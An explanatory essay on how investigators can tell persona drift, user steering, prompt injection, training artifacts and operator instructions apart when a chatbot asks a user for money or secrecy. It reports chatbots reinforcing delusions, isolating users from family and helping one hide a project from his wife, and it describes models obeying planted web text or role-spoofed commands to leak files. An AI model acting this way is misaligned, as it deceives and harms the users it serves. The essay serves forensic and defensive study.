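# Telling persona drift from prompt injection when a chatbot asks for money or secrecy

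## Five ways a chatbot comes to ask for money or secrecy

Chatbots sometimes ask users for money, urge them to buy something, or tell them to keep the conversation from a spouse or parent. Such a request can look the same whether a fraudster planted it, the company behind the product ordered it, or the language model behind the chatbot arrived at it during a long role-play. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, describe the general difficulty as one of attribution. An investigator has to separate what an AI system did from what its user requested, knew or intended. They judge that digital forensics still struggles to do this.

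### How the model writes a reply

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages in making a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. To do this well, it has to represent the people in the text to some extent, including what they know, what they want and how they talk. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so that the Assistant's lines are helpful and accurate. When a user sends a message, the software adds it to a transcript and the model writes the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story, though they are unsure how complete this account is. A persona, in this sense, is the character a model is playing, whether the default Assistant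 or another.

The transcript contains more than the user sees. It usually opens with the system prompt, which holds instructions from the operator, the company or person deploying the chatbot. It may then include memory, which is text the software saved in earlier sessions and adds back. The messages of the current conversation follow, along with any web pages, emails or files the model has opened. All this text is called the context, and the model continues it. Labels mark who each part came from, and some developers train models to rank the system prompt above both the user's messages and material from tools. This training only makes models tend to follow the ranking. A sentence on a web page can still affect the next reply, just as a sentence from the user can, because every part of the context enters the same computation.

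The context's maximum length and chance also matter for an investigation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in 2025 in which the company's model Claude ran a small office shop for about a month. Claude needed tools for keeping notes because the full history would not have fitted in its context. A long companion chat can also reach the limit, so the software may have dropped or condensed the opening turns by the time a strange request appears. Because the software normally draws each next word at random from a range of probable ones, the same context can produce a request for money on one run and none on the next.

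### The five causes

Persona drift is a shift away from the default assistant character during a conversation that no one ordered. The new character may be a neglected lover or a captive AI, which has reasons within the story to ask for help and secrecy. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of such shifts inside models, concludes that leaving the Assistant persona can lead to harmful traits but does not always do so. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) recounts the experience of Micky Small, a screenwriter who used ChatGPT to work on her scripts. By her account, she was doing her regular writing when it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes" as her scribe. This looks like drift, but her drafts may have supplied some of the fiction, and her recollection alone cannot settle whether they did.

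User steering means that the user's own messages push the model towards a character or a request, deliberately or not. Writing to a chatbot as though it were a prisoner invites it to play one and ask for help escaping. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York who went from discussing philosophy with ChatGPT to believing that it was alive. He spent $900 on a computer setup meant to free it from its maker, OpenAI.

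Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. This section deals with third-party injection, in which an outsider plants the text. The injection is indirect when it reaches the model through something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a stored memory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one example, the EchoLeak vulnerability, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data without any action by its user.

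A training artifact is a behaviour that comes from how developers trained the model, not from the particular conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suggested that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Training on a narrow task can also alter behaviour far outside it. Researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models went on to express a desire to harm humans, a result known as emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, training on such code strengthens the sort of character that would write it, including that character's other traits.

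Finally, the request can come from an operator instruction, a line in the system prompt that calls for it or makes it likely. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial products and found that roughly 40% contained at least one instruction working against users' interests. One such instruction told the model to redirect the conversation without the user asking. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how commercial instructions affect a model's advice. In one scenario, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the system prompt told it to promote the voucher, it did so and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

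On platforms where users publish characters for one another, the user who writes a character does part of the operator's job. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, includes one woman's account of a gentlemanly companion that turned possessive and threatened suicide when she wanted to leave. The character came from a book she did not know, in which he has a mental illness, so the text that prompted this behavior may have been in his description from the start. An investigator who saw only her messages and the companion's replies could mistake the behavior for drift.

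### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different fix. Ezell and colleagues point out that filtering what the model reads and blocking pages that carry malicious text can both counter an injection. Neither measure would have helped in May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The remedy in that case was to change the prompt. A training artifact may require retraining the model or returning to an older one. To counter drift and steering, an operator can shorten sessions, restore the default persona or clear the memory.

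Liability depends only partly on why the chatbot misbehaved. Lin and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a company's customer service bot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate. They also cite a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison for writing system prompts to get around the ethical constraints of their companion app. The two legal systems differ, but on this evidence an operator may be liable for a statement it never told the bot to make, and developers can face criminal punishment for instructions they write deliberately.

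The cause also determines whom to warn. Planted text puts at risk everyone whose chatbot reads the same page, possibly across several products. An operator instruction affects the customers of one product, and a training artifact affects the users of every product built on that model. If the user's own messages were the main cause, a public scam warning would lead people to look for a scammer who doesn't exist.

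### A constructed case

The following case is invented. A married man uses a companion app whose character, Mara, can search the web and keeps a memory of earlier sessions. One evening he complains about his marriage, tells Mara that she is more real to him than most people, and at turn 52 asks her to look something up, whereupon the model opens a web page. At turn 60 Mara asks him for 200 dollars and tells him not to mention it to his wife. (A turn here is one message from the user together with the reply.)

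Much of the setting is ordinary. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found in-app currencies in all of them, along with characters that professed a bond with the user very soon after the first exchange. The study's sessions were short, so they provide little evidence about what happens by turn 60. The table lists what we would expect to see in Mara's case under each cause. A "fresh session" is a new conversation in the same account.

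| Cause | Timing | Wording | Other accounts | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona drift | After a run of replies less and less like the default assistant | In the character's voice, with reasons taken from the shared story | Similar characters, but different sums and pretexts | Gone, unless memory restores the character |
| User steering | After messages that suggest or reward the idea | Repeats the user's own premises and phrases | Only where users write in a similar way | Returns if the user writes the same way again or memory holds the premise |
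| Third-party injection | Soon after the model reads the planted text, or later if memory stored it | Details foreign to the conversation, such as a link or account | Any account that reads the same material | Gone, unless the model rereads the source or memory kept it |
| Training artifact | Tied to a type of topic more than to any event | Stock phrases common to many users, with vague or invented details | Any product on the same model version, often from the date of an update | Returns at some rate in similar conversations |
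| Operator instruction | At a point the instruction sets, such as a disclosure or the end of a free allowance | A consistent pitch, often with the product's own prices | Accounts on the same system prompt, but not other products on the same model | Returns until the operator changes the prompt |

These are inferences from the definitions, and every column has exceptions. For example, drift can be sudden. During the shop experiment, Claude invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee and then, by Anthropic's account, seemed to snap into role-playing a real human. Anthropic never found out what triggered it.

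Wording is weak evidence when someone has chosen it carefully. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a reply whether an operator's goal lay behind a sales push, and scored them by AUROC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The classifiers scored 93% to 98% when the system prompt stated the goal without asking for concealment. When the prompt told the assistant to hide the goal and sound neutral, they scored only 53% to 61%, and two human annotators were right 56% and 66% of the time on 50 such replies. Training on examples of concealment brought the score on unfamiliar models up to 84%, so the replies still carry some signal, but a detector needs training on similar examples to pick it up.

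Comparison across accounts and sessions is harder to fake, but it can take many sessions. If a training artifact produces the request in one out of ten fresh sessions, there is about a 35% chance that it won't appear in any of ten fresh sessions.

### Who would receive the money

Unlike most chatbot misbehaviour, a request for money could benefit someone. Mara's 200 dollars might go to a working account outside the app, to the operator, or to nobody.

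A working outside account points towards injection. Bank account numbers and cryptocurrency addresses are long strings, so a made-up one will almost never lead to an account from which somebody can draw money. If the account exists and belongs to a stranger, somebody probably put its details where the model would read them. But payment details in a reply are not always a sign of fraud. In the shop experiment, Claude for a time told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had invented. Because Venmo usernames are short, an invented one may happen to belong to an uninvolved person. A model may also reproduce real payment details from its training data, such as a charity's. The investigator therefore has to find out whether the account exists, who opened it and when, and whether other users' money has gone there too.

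When a chatbot asks for money that would go to the operator, the operator may have instructed it to, but other causes explain the request nearly as well. In the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, users can spend in-app currency on items for the character, and Replika's avatar expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. A model playing a character in such an app could ask for a present because presents fit the setting, without any instruction to do so in the system prompt. The researchers disagreed over whether a character's message of thanks after a purchase counted as a manipulative design.

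Sometimes nobody gains from the request. James spent $900 on computer equipment, and neither a fraudster nor OpenAI had any evident interest in the purchase. This makes drift, steering or a training artifact more likely. But an injection can also end with no payee if the attacker mistyped the address or closed the account before anyone checked.

### From whom the secret is kept

Chatbots can set users apart from their families without any fraudster involved, though Mara's request for secrecy from a wife readily suggests fraud, since a relative who hears of a payment may stop it. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one participant's chatbot companion told her that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her, and that it would stay by her side even if others did not understand her. According to a CNN report carried by the local station KION, ChatGPT gave James instructions for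 building the system while deceiving his wife about it. But James said he had already suggested the cover story to her, that he was making something like Amazon's Alexa, and the chatbot praised it as "disarming". Secrecy from family is thus compatible with all five causes, and who first proposed it is often more informative than the fact that it occurred.

Secrecy from the operator is more informative about the cause. James also hid his project from OpenAI because he feared the company would shut it down. A company has little reason to tell its chatbot to conspire against it, so drift, steering or an outsider trying to avoid the company's fraud controls is more likely than an operator instruction. The exception is a product that sells the conspiracy as entertainment, with the chatbot playing a runaway AI.

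A chatbot may also keep a secret from the user, and the visible conversation may then show no sign of it. One system prompt in Lin and colleagues' collection forbids the model from revealing that it is using the user's information and tells it to work that information in without explanation. An attacker has the same motive to add a line asking for silence. Concealment from the user therefore suggests that somebody wrote an instruction, and the full context is the place to look for it.

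Even then, the model may write about a secret that nobody gave it. In an example Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4's private reasoning was made to begin with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock aim of dangerous machines in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it very implausible that training had rewarded such a goal, and think it more likely that the model picked a plausible secret for an AI character to have.

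### Causes that act together

A request may have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain, in which design choices leave a system open to failure and something in its surroundings then triggers the failure. An operator's instruction produces the request only if the model's training allows it, as tests by Jiang and colleagues illustrate. When openly told to push a product, Google's Gemini models complied in 86% to 91% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded about 2% under any version of the instruction.

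Planted text can also install a persona, and this combination is the easiest to misread. OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert analyzed, stores a persona, a user profile and selected memories in plain text files, and loads stored facts from such files into the context. Suppose that Mara works similarly, and that a page she opened last week contained text that got the model to rewrite her character as a woman in trouble with debts. Tonight's session starts with the new character. The request at turn 60 comes in her own voice after an hour of growing intimacy, so tonight's messages look like drift. The page she opened at turn 52 is harmless. Removing last week's text or shortening the conversation might have prevented the request, and replaying the session with each change separately can show how much each factor contributed. An operator who saw only the drift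 would end the session but leave the altered file to load again the next evening.

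## How a conversation changes the character a chatbot plays

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation. If a companion chatbot talks about films at turn 5 and pleads for money at turn 60, the cause must be what the transcript now contains, how this model responds to such a transcript, or chance. The user wrote much of that transcript in response to the model's own replies. Persona drift and user steering are hard to tell apart because the same messages produce both.

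Researchers use the term "persona drift" for two changes that can run in opposite directions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) applies it to a model that gradually departs from the role its instructions gave it. One proposed explanation is attention decay, in which the system prompt has less influence on the next reply as it becomes a smaller part of the growing conversation. A model that loses its assigned role may fall back on the default assistant. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models began as cold or sarcastic characters and moved back towards their default manner over many turns, although Gemini 2.5 Flash kept up the sarcasm far better than the other two.

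Drifting away from the default assistant is more likely to lead a chatbot to ask for money than drifting toward it. A companion app can show drift in both directions. Mara, the invented companion who asked her user for 200 dollars, starts away from the default because the operator's instructions describe a character. If those instructions come to influence her less, she may become more like an ordinary assistant and less likely to ask.

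### Measuring the distance from the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* reports the most direct measurements of drift. They come from three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Having the weights let the researchers read the models' activations, the thousands of numbers a model computes at each step as it processes text.

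The researchers began with 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to bring out differences of character, for example by asking how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. A second language model judged whether each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. For each role, they averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a role vector, a list of numbers that describes the model's internal state when it plays, say, a ghost. They also averaged the activations for the model answering as itself, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".

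The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations, multiply the average by the axis entry by entry, and add up the products. The sum is called the projection. A high projection means the model's state resembles the default assistant's, and a low one means it resembles the average of the other roles.

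An axis built this way might only capture a difference between two sets of prompts, so the researchers checked it in two ways. First, they used a standard statistical method to find the main direction in which the role vectors differ, without labeling which state is the Assistant's. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to one end, and the direction largely agreed with the axis.

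They also altered the activations while the models were writing. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, like that of the chatbot that told Micky Small it had been with her "through lifetimes". This second check is more important than the first because it shows that movement along the axis can cause a change of character as well as accompany it.

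### Which conversations move the model

The researchers had other language models play the user to see how the position changes during a conversation. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: help with code, help with writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI. The models under test had no system prompt.

The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in the coding and writing conversations, but moved far towards the non-Assistant end in the therapy-like and philosophical ones, although no simulated user was trying to break the default persona. The pattern held for all three models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

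The researchers then grouped the user messages by meaning to see which kinds preceded high or low projections. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions kept the model close to the Assistant. Projections were low after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. In Mara's case, the husband discloses something painful when he complains about his marriage. He wants sympathy and has not asked her to become anyone else.

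The researchers acknowledge that using simulated users is a weakness of the study. A language model playing a distressed person may be more articulate and persistent than a real one, and it never leaves the conversation to do something else. Fifteen turns is also short compared with a companion chat that lasts for months.

### Why drift and steering are hard to separate

The researchers concluded that the model's position depends most strongly on the user's latest message and less on where the model was before, and this is their most important finding for an investigation. They converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how well each message predicted the model's position in its next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation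 in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

The users' messages were themselves responses to the model, so this result doesn't show that all drift is steering by the user, one message at a time. A tender reply from the model at turn 11 may do much to prompt a user's confession at turn 12, but the regression attributes the whole effect to the confession.

The 10% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks that earlier turns matter. Suppose the latest message alone determined the model's position. The movement between two replies would then depend on the latest message and the one before it, but the regression included only the latest. On simple assumptions, the regression could explain a share of (1 − ρ)/2 of that movement, where ρ is the correlation between one position and the next. That share is 50% if successive positions are uncorrelated, and 10% if ρ is 0.8, which is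 plausible when people stay on one subject. We might therefore see a figure of 10% even if earlier turns had no influence, so we can't use it to measure how much influence they have.

Steering and drift may have the same effect on the model, but they differ in what the user's messages contain. A user steers by asking for a character, supplying its premises or encouraging it when it first appears. Drift is a change that no message asked for or supplied. If the husband writes, "You must hate being locked in there. What would it cost to get you out?", he has supplied the prisoner, the motive and the idea of a price. Telling Mara that she is more real to him than most people supplies only intimacy. If she then asks for 200 dollars to pay her debts, the debts came from the model or from some text he did not write.

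A single conversation can contain both changes that the user steers and changes that nobody asked for. In one that the researchers staged, the user insists that Qwen is conscious ("You're not just pattern matching"), and Qwen hedges at first but later agrees. Then the user mentions that relatives are worried. Qwen answers, "But she can't see what you see", and calls the user a pioneer. The user had asked Qwen to admit to being conscious, not to side against the family. Mentioning the family's worry, if anything, invited Qwen to do the opposite.

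### What the earlier conversation adds

A cleaner way to test whether history matters is to keep the latest message fixed and change what comes before it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this with real conversations from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, while using chatbots. They gave a model the exact transcript up to one of the user's messages, collected a single reply, and had another model judge whether it showed any of 16 worrying behaviours. Each test used the original transcript, so the new replies never became part of the conversation.

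Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing the user's false beliefs, by about 4 percentage points, and the rate of relationship behaviours, such as professing romantic feelings, by about 6. These increases remained after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the added text. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The earlier conversation therefore has its own effect, but it includes the user's messages as well as the chatbot's, so the experiment does not separate drift from steering by the user.

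The differences between models were much larger than these shifts. Given the same histories, GPT-5.4 showed relationship behaviours in 11.1% of replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 27.0% and a version of Grok 4.20 in 53.4%. The judge model agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, so small differences deserve little weight, but the differences between these models are large.

Delusional behaviours appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on these conversations, the rate fell to 50.3%. They expected a fall because they had picked the conversations for their harmful replies, and such a selection favours replies that were unusually bad by chance. The same applies to any complaint about a chatbot, because it reaches an investigator on the strength of one alarming reply that the model might not write again.

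A longer conversation does not always make a chatbot more harmful, and its effect is not always gradual. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, includes comments from people who read its transcripts. One described GPT-4o calming the user and recommending professional help for five turns, then switching at around turn 7 and escalating rapidly. Another reported that the same model's replies showed no recognition that something was wrong until close to turn 15. GPT-5, used through its API, went from reinforcing delusions to offering help. These comments describe particular transcripts and give no rates, but they suggest that a sudden change is not proof of a cause other than drift.

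### Long working sessions

In the simulations, models stayed close to the Assistant during coding conversations, but those conversations were short. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, examined 57 long sessions that people had carried out with AI agents, 48 of them on software and most of the rest on research or manuscript writing. At chosen points they copied the session and asked the copy a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was, so that the original session was unaffected. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers compared them with answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences but answer "Python" after hours of debugging.

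Of the 23 models tested on one of the sessions, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Most of the drift came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift in 1,500 steps.

Qwen 3 32B drifted in all 57 sessions here but stayed close to the Assistant in the coding conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, perhaps because the two studies measured it at different moments. *The Assistant Axis* measured the model while it was answering questions about code, whereas this study stopped the work to ask the model about itself. Hours of collaboration may not show in a model's answers to technical questions but still affect its answer to the first personal one. This could happen when a user turns to a chatbot for sympathy after a long day's work with it.

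When a session grows too long, the software often compacts it, replacing older turns with a summary. Ding and colleagues also compared the scores before and after 169 such events and found almost no change, an average of −0.03 points. This suggests that operators can't rely on compaction to correct drift. If an app had summarised the early turns of Mara's chat, that would not show that her character had been reset.

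A short reminder worked much better. In one set of tests, the average score was 1.54 without any intervention and 2.91 after a brief exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it how to answer tersely. Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to around 2.0. Some of the benefit therefore comes from any brisk, practical interruption, which fits the finding that practical requests keep a model close to its Assistant persona. Questioning a drifted chatbot in its own session may also change its behaviour, which is a good reason to question a copy of the session instead.

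Averaged over the 57 sessions, the main judge model found a shift of about 0.17 points, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so even the direction of the drift depended on the judge. The ranking of models varied less from judge to judge. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16, and GPT-6 by 0.01. These results suggest that newer models can still drift, though some hardly do. Naming a favourite programming language is also very different from asking for money, and the study does not connect the two.

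### Where conversations tend to settle

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where models end up as a conversation goes on. They had models debate controversial topics with copies of themselves for 20 turns, then converted the replies to embeddings and subtracted what was common to each topic. Starting from the same opening statement, each model moved into its own region of the embedding space, and the regions stayed distinct across topics. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, after the physics term for a state in which a system tends to settle.

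When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the region where its partner would have ended up on its own. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about a quarter. Models also picked up habits from their partners. Those paired with Claude Haiku began commenting on the conversation itself, and those paired with GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

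Ko and Geiping recount a more dramatic case that Anthropic had observed earlier. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and finally to writing in symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied a little more warmly than the other had.

No human took part in these debates, and a person is a different sort of partner. Even so, the results make it harder to compare users' reports. If several users of one product report that their companion has declared itself a captive spirit, the cause could be planted text or an operator's instruction, but it could also be an attractor, a pattern that the model tends to fall into. The reports would point to a common source only if they also shared an arbitrary detail, such as the same working account number, which an attractor would be unlikely to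 produce for many users.

A model's susceptibility to drift also seems to vary with the kind of conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest to move in the debates but among the models that drifted most in the coding sessions, at 0.83 points. It may be more easily influenced by a collaborator than by an opponent, or the coding session may have affected it more because a Claude model wrote that session. Either way, an investigator cannot assume that a model's drift in one setting predicts its drift in a companion app.

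### From a changed character to a harmful reply

*The Assistant Axis* also tested whether distance from the Assistant makes harm more likely. The researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles and an innocuous question, recorded the projection of its reply, and then asked something harmful, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack. They used 2,750 opening turns and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model complied more often when its first reply lay further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squared, these correlations mean that the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance.

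How often the model gives harmful replies also depends on which character it has taken on. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complies with harmful requests more often. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, so a high projection was more informative in this experiment than a low one. The harmful replies were answers to users' dangerous questions, so the correlations may not hold for a character that asks for money on its own initiative.

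The researchers describe three ways a conversation went wrong in their case studies. In the first, the user breaks the default persona with a single message, known as a jailbreak. In their example, a message told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the projection was low from the first reply. It recovered as the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the user then requested a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, though it had answered every earlier question of that kind. In the second, the user escalates slowly over many turns. These first two patterns are forms of steering, though the slow one need not be deliberate.

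In the third, the conversation derails because of its subject. A simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen offered to always be there to listen. When the user resolved never to talk to anyone else again, it promised to stay forever and did not suggest seeking other company. This case comes closest to what Mara's user would have gone through. The researchers find it particularly concerning because it exposes people to harm they did not seek.

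### Measuring drift from text alone

Most investigators will have no access to activations. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use a measure that needs only the chatbot's answers. Before the conversation starts, they ask the character a set of questions about its concerns, emotions and motives. At turn t they ask again, convert both sets of answers to embeddings, and calculate

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

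where E₀ and Eₜ are the embeddings of the first and later answers. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so identical answers give a drift of 0, and the value grows as the meanings diverge. The starting point here is the character's own first answers, which suits a companion app better than the default assistant does. Mara's answers at turn 60 would be compared with Mara's at turn 1.

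The number needs careful interpretation because it reflects any change in the character, whether it has become more possessive or just learned more about the user's day. Answers also vary by chance, so an investigator should first repeat the questions at a single turn to measure how much they differ when the conversation hasn't changed. Operators rarely ask such questions at the start of a real conversation, so the investigator usually has to reconstruct both moments afterwards, using the same model and the full context.

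Luo and Laban also found that odd behaviour can come from how the software labels messages, rather than from their wording. In conversations between two models, one often began to speak as though it were the other, a failure known as echoing. When the software passed on the history in the usual way, human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. They found none when the software marked each earlier message as the model's own or its partner's. If a companion starts to voice its user's money troubles as its own, it is worth checking how the app labels messages.

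### What a projection can prove

Anthropic presents monitoring along the Assistant Axis as a way to detect when a model begins to drift. This seems reasonable for a developer watching its own model. Using the projection to explain a past request is harder, because it requires the model's weights and the exact context, and for most commercial products only the company that made the model has the weights. None of the three models in the study is among the most capable, and the researchers switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, so the axis may behave differently in a current commercial model.

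The investigator also needs a baseline for the character. A companion chatbot playing its part as designed will have a low projection even in an uneventful conversation, so a low value at turn 60 is informative only if it is below that character's usual range.

Even an unusual fall in the projection would not identify the cause, because planted text would probably produce one too. The role vectors come from instructions to play a character, and the insider-trading message lowered the projection at once. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar axis by running each prompt with and without an instruction to role-play. None of these studies planted a persona through a web page or a stored memory, but the model reads such text in the same context as the conversation, and if it adopts the persona, there is little reason to expect a different projection. Timing helps somewhat, since a drop right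 after the model opens a page is suspicious, but one emotional message from the user can cause an equally abrupt drop.

Whether a low projection causes the bad behaviour is itself in dispute. The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* replayed their case studies with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the model, they changed the activations h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

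Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is a chosen minimum. The formula changes h only when the projection is below τ, adding just enough to raise it to τ. With capping, Qwen no longer reinforced the user's delusions when given the same messages. Across a large set of jailbreaks, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss of ability on standard tests.

Ding and colleagues got a different result when they pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the Assistant after a long coding session. As they increased the push, the projection recovered as intended, but the model's answers to personal questions did not become more assistant-like and, if anything, scored slightly worse. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the other one set a minimum at eight layers and counted harmful replies, while theirs added a fixed push at one layer and scored tone. Still,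 if restoring the projection can leave behaviour unchanged, a low projection when a chatbot makes a request does not establish that drift caused the request.

A normal projection doesn't rule out outside interference either. An attacker doesn't need the chatbot to play a lovelorn character if the default assistant will pass on a payment link in its usual helpful tone, and such a reply could fall at the Assistant end of the axis.

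## How outside text plants a request

An outsider's text can make a chatbot ask for money only if the outsider puts it where the chatbot's software will fetch it, the software adds it to the context, and the model follows it instead of treating it as information. Researchers have counted a good deal of planted text on the web but have rarely seen what a deployed chatbot did after reading it, so an investigator who finds such text on a page still has to show that the software added it to the context and that the model followed it.

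### From the page to the context

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web, along with results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, about 70% of them in places a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata written for search engines, and the headers a server sends ahead of the page. Site owners also hid most of the instructions they put in the page itself, for instance by matching the text to the background colour.

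Attackers don't need to hide the text, though. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists 22 techniques for planting or disguising instructions. Plain visible text was the most common way of delivering them, at 37.8%, sometimes in a footer that few visitors read. Khodayari and colleagues' results probably differ because they searched a general crawl for known phrases, while Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring.

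Someone other than a site's owner may have planted the text. About a fifth of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in material supplied by third parties, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in user comments and similar contributions. A page on a reputable site may therefore still contain planted text. Emails, shared documents and posts on networks for AI agents can contain it too.

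When Mara, the invented companion, looks something up, the app's software fetches the page and converts it before adding it to the context. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received the page's code, which still contained signs that the text was hidden. An instruction in a server header reaches the model only if the software passes headers on. An investigator therefore needs to know how the app converts pages as well as what the page contained.

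### Why a model may follow a page

The software labels each part of the context, so a model has the information it needs to tell a web page from a user's message. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal states follow those labels. They put the same passages of web text under five labels (system prompt, user, private reasoning, reply and tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

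They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output, the label a web page would carry. Because the style of the text outweighed its label, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

An agent was also more likely to obey a planted command when it registered the command more strongly as the user's. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarising a web page came across a planted command to upload a private file. It obeyed in 2% of trials in the group where the command registered least strongly as the user's, and in 70% of trials in the group where it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues examined activations in four models, all small by current standards.

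Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found a similar weakness in recent commercial models. They compared how often a model carried out a task when the user requested it and when text in a tool result imitated the user. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%, so the source made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the imitation less often than the user, at 22.0% compared with 34.8%. In a simpler test with everyday tasks such as sorting email, Gemini 3.1 Pro did the planted task in 72.5% of runs, and every other model did it in more than 95%. The conditions favoured the attacker because the planted text reached the models unchanged, whereas a real product might filter or alter it first.

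The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Ye and colleagues conclude that style dominates, while Edelman and colleagues found that models rely on both style and formatting, in proportions that vary by model. In a small-scale simulation, training a model to ignore imitations of the user's style left it more exposed to imitations of the formatting. The difference matters in practice because fake formatting stands out in a saved copy of a page, but a casual sentence in a user's style may not. Under either account, a log that labels a passage as tool output shows where the passage came from, but not how the model treated it.

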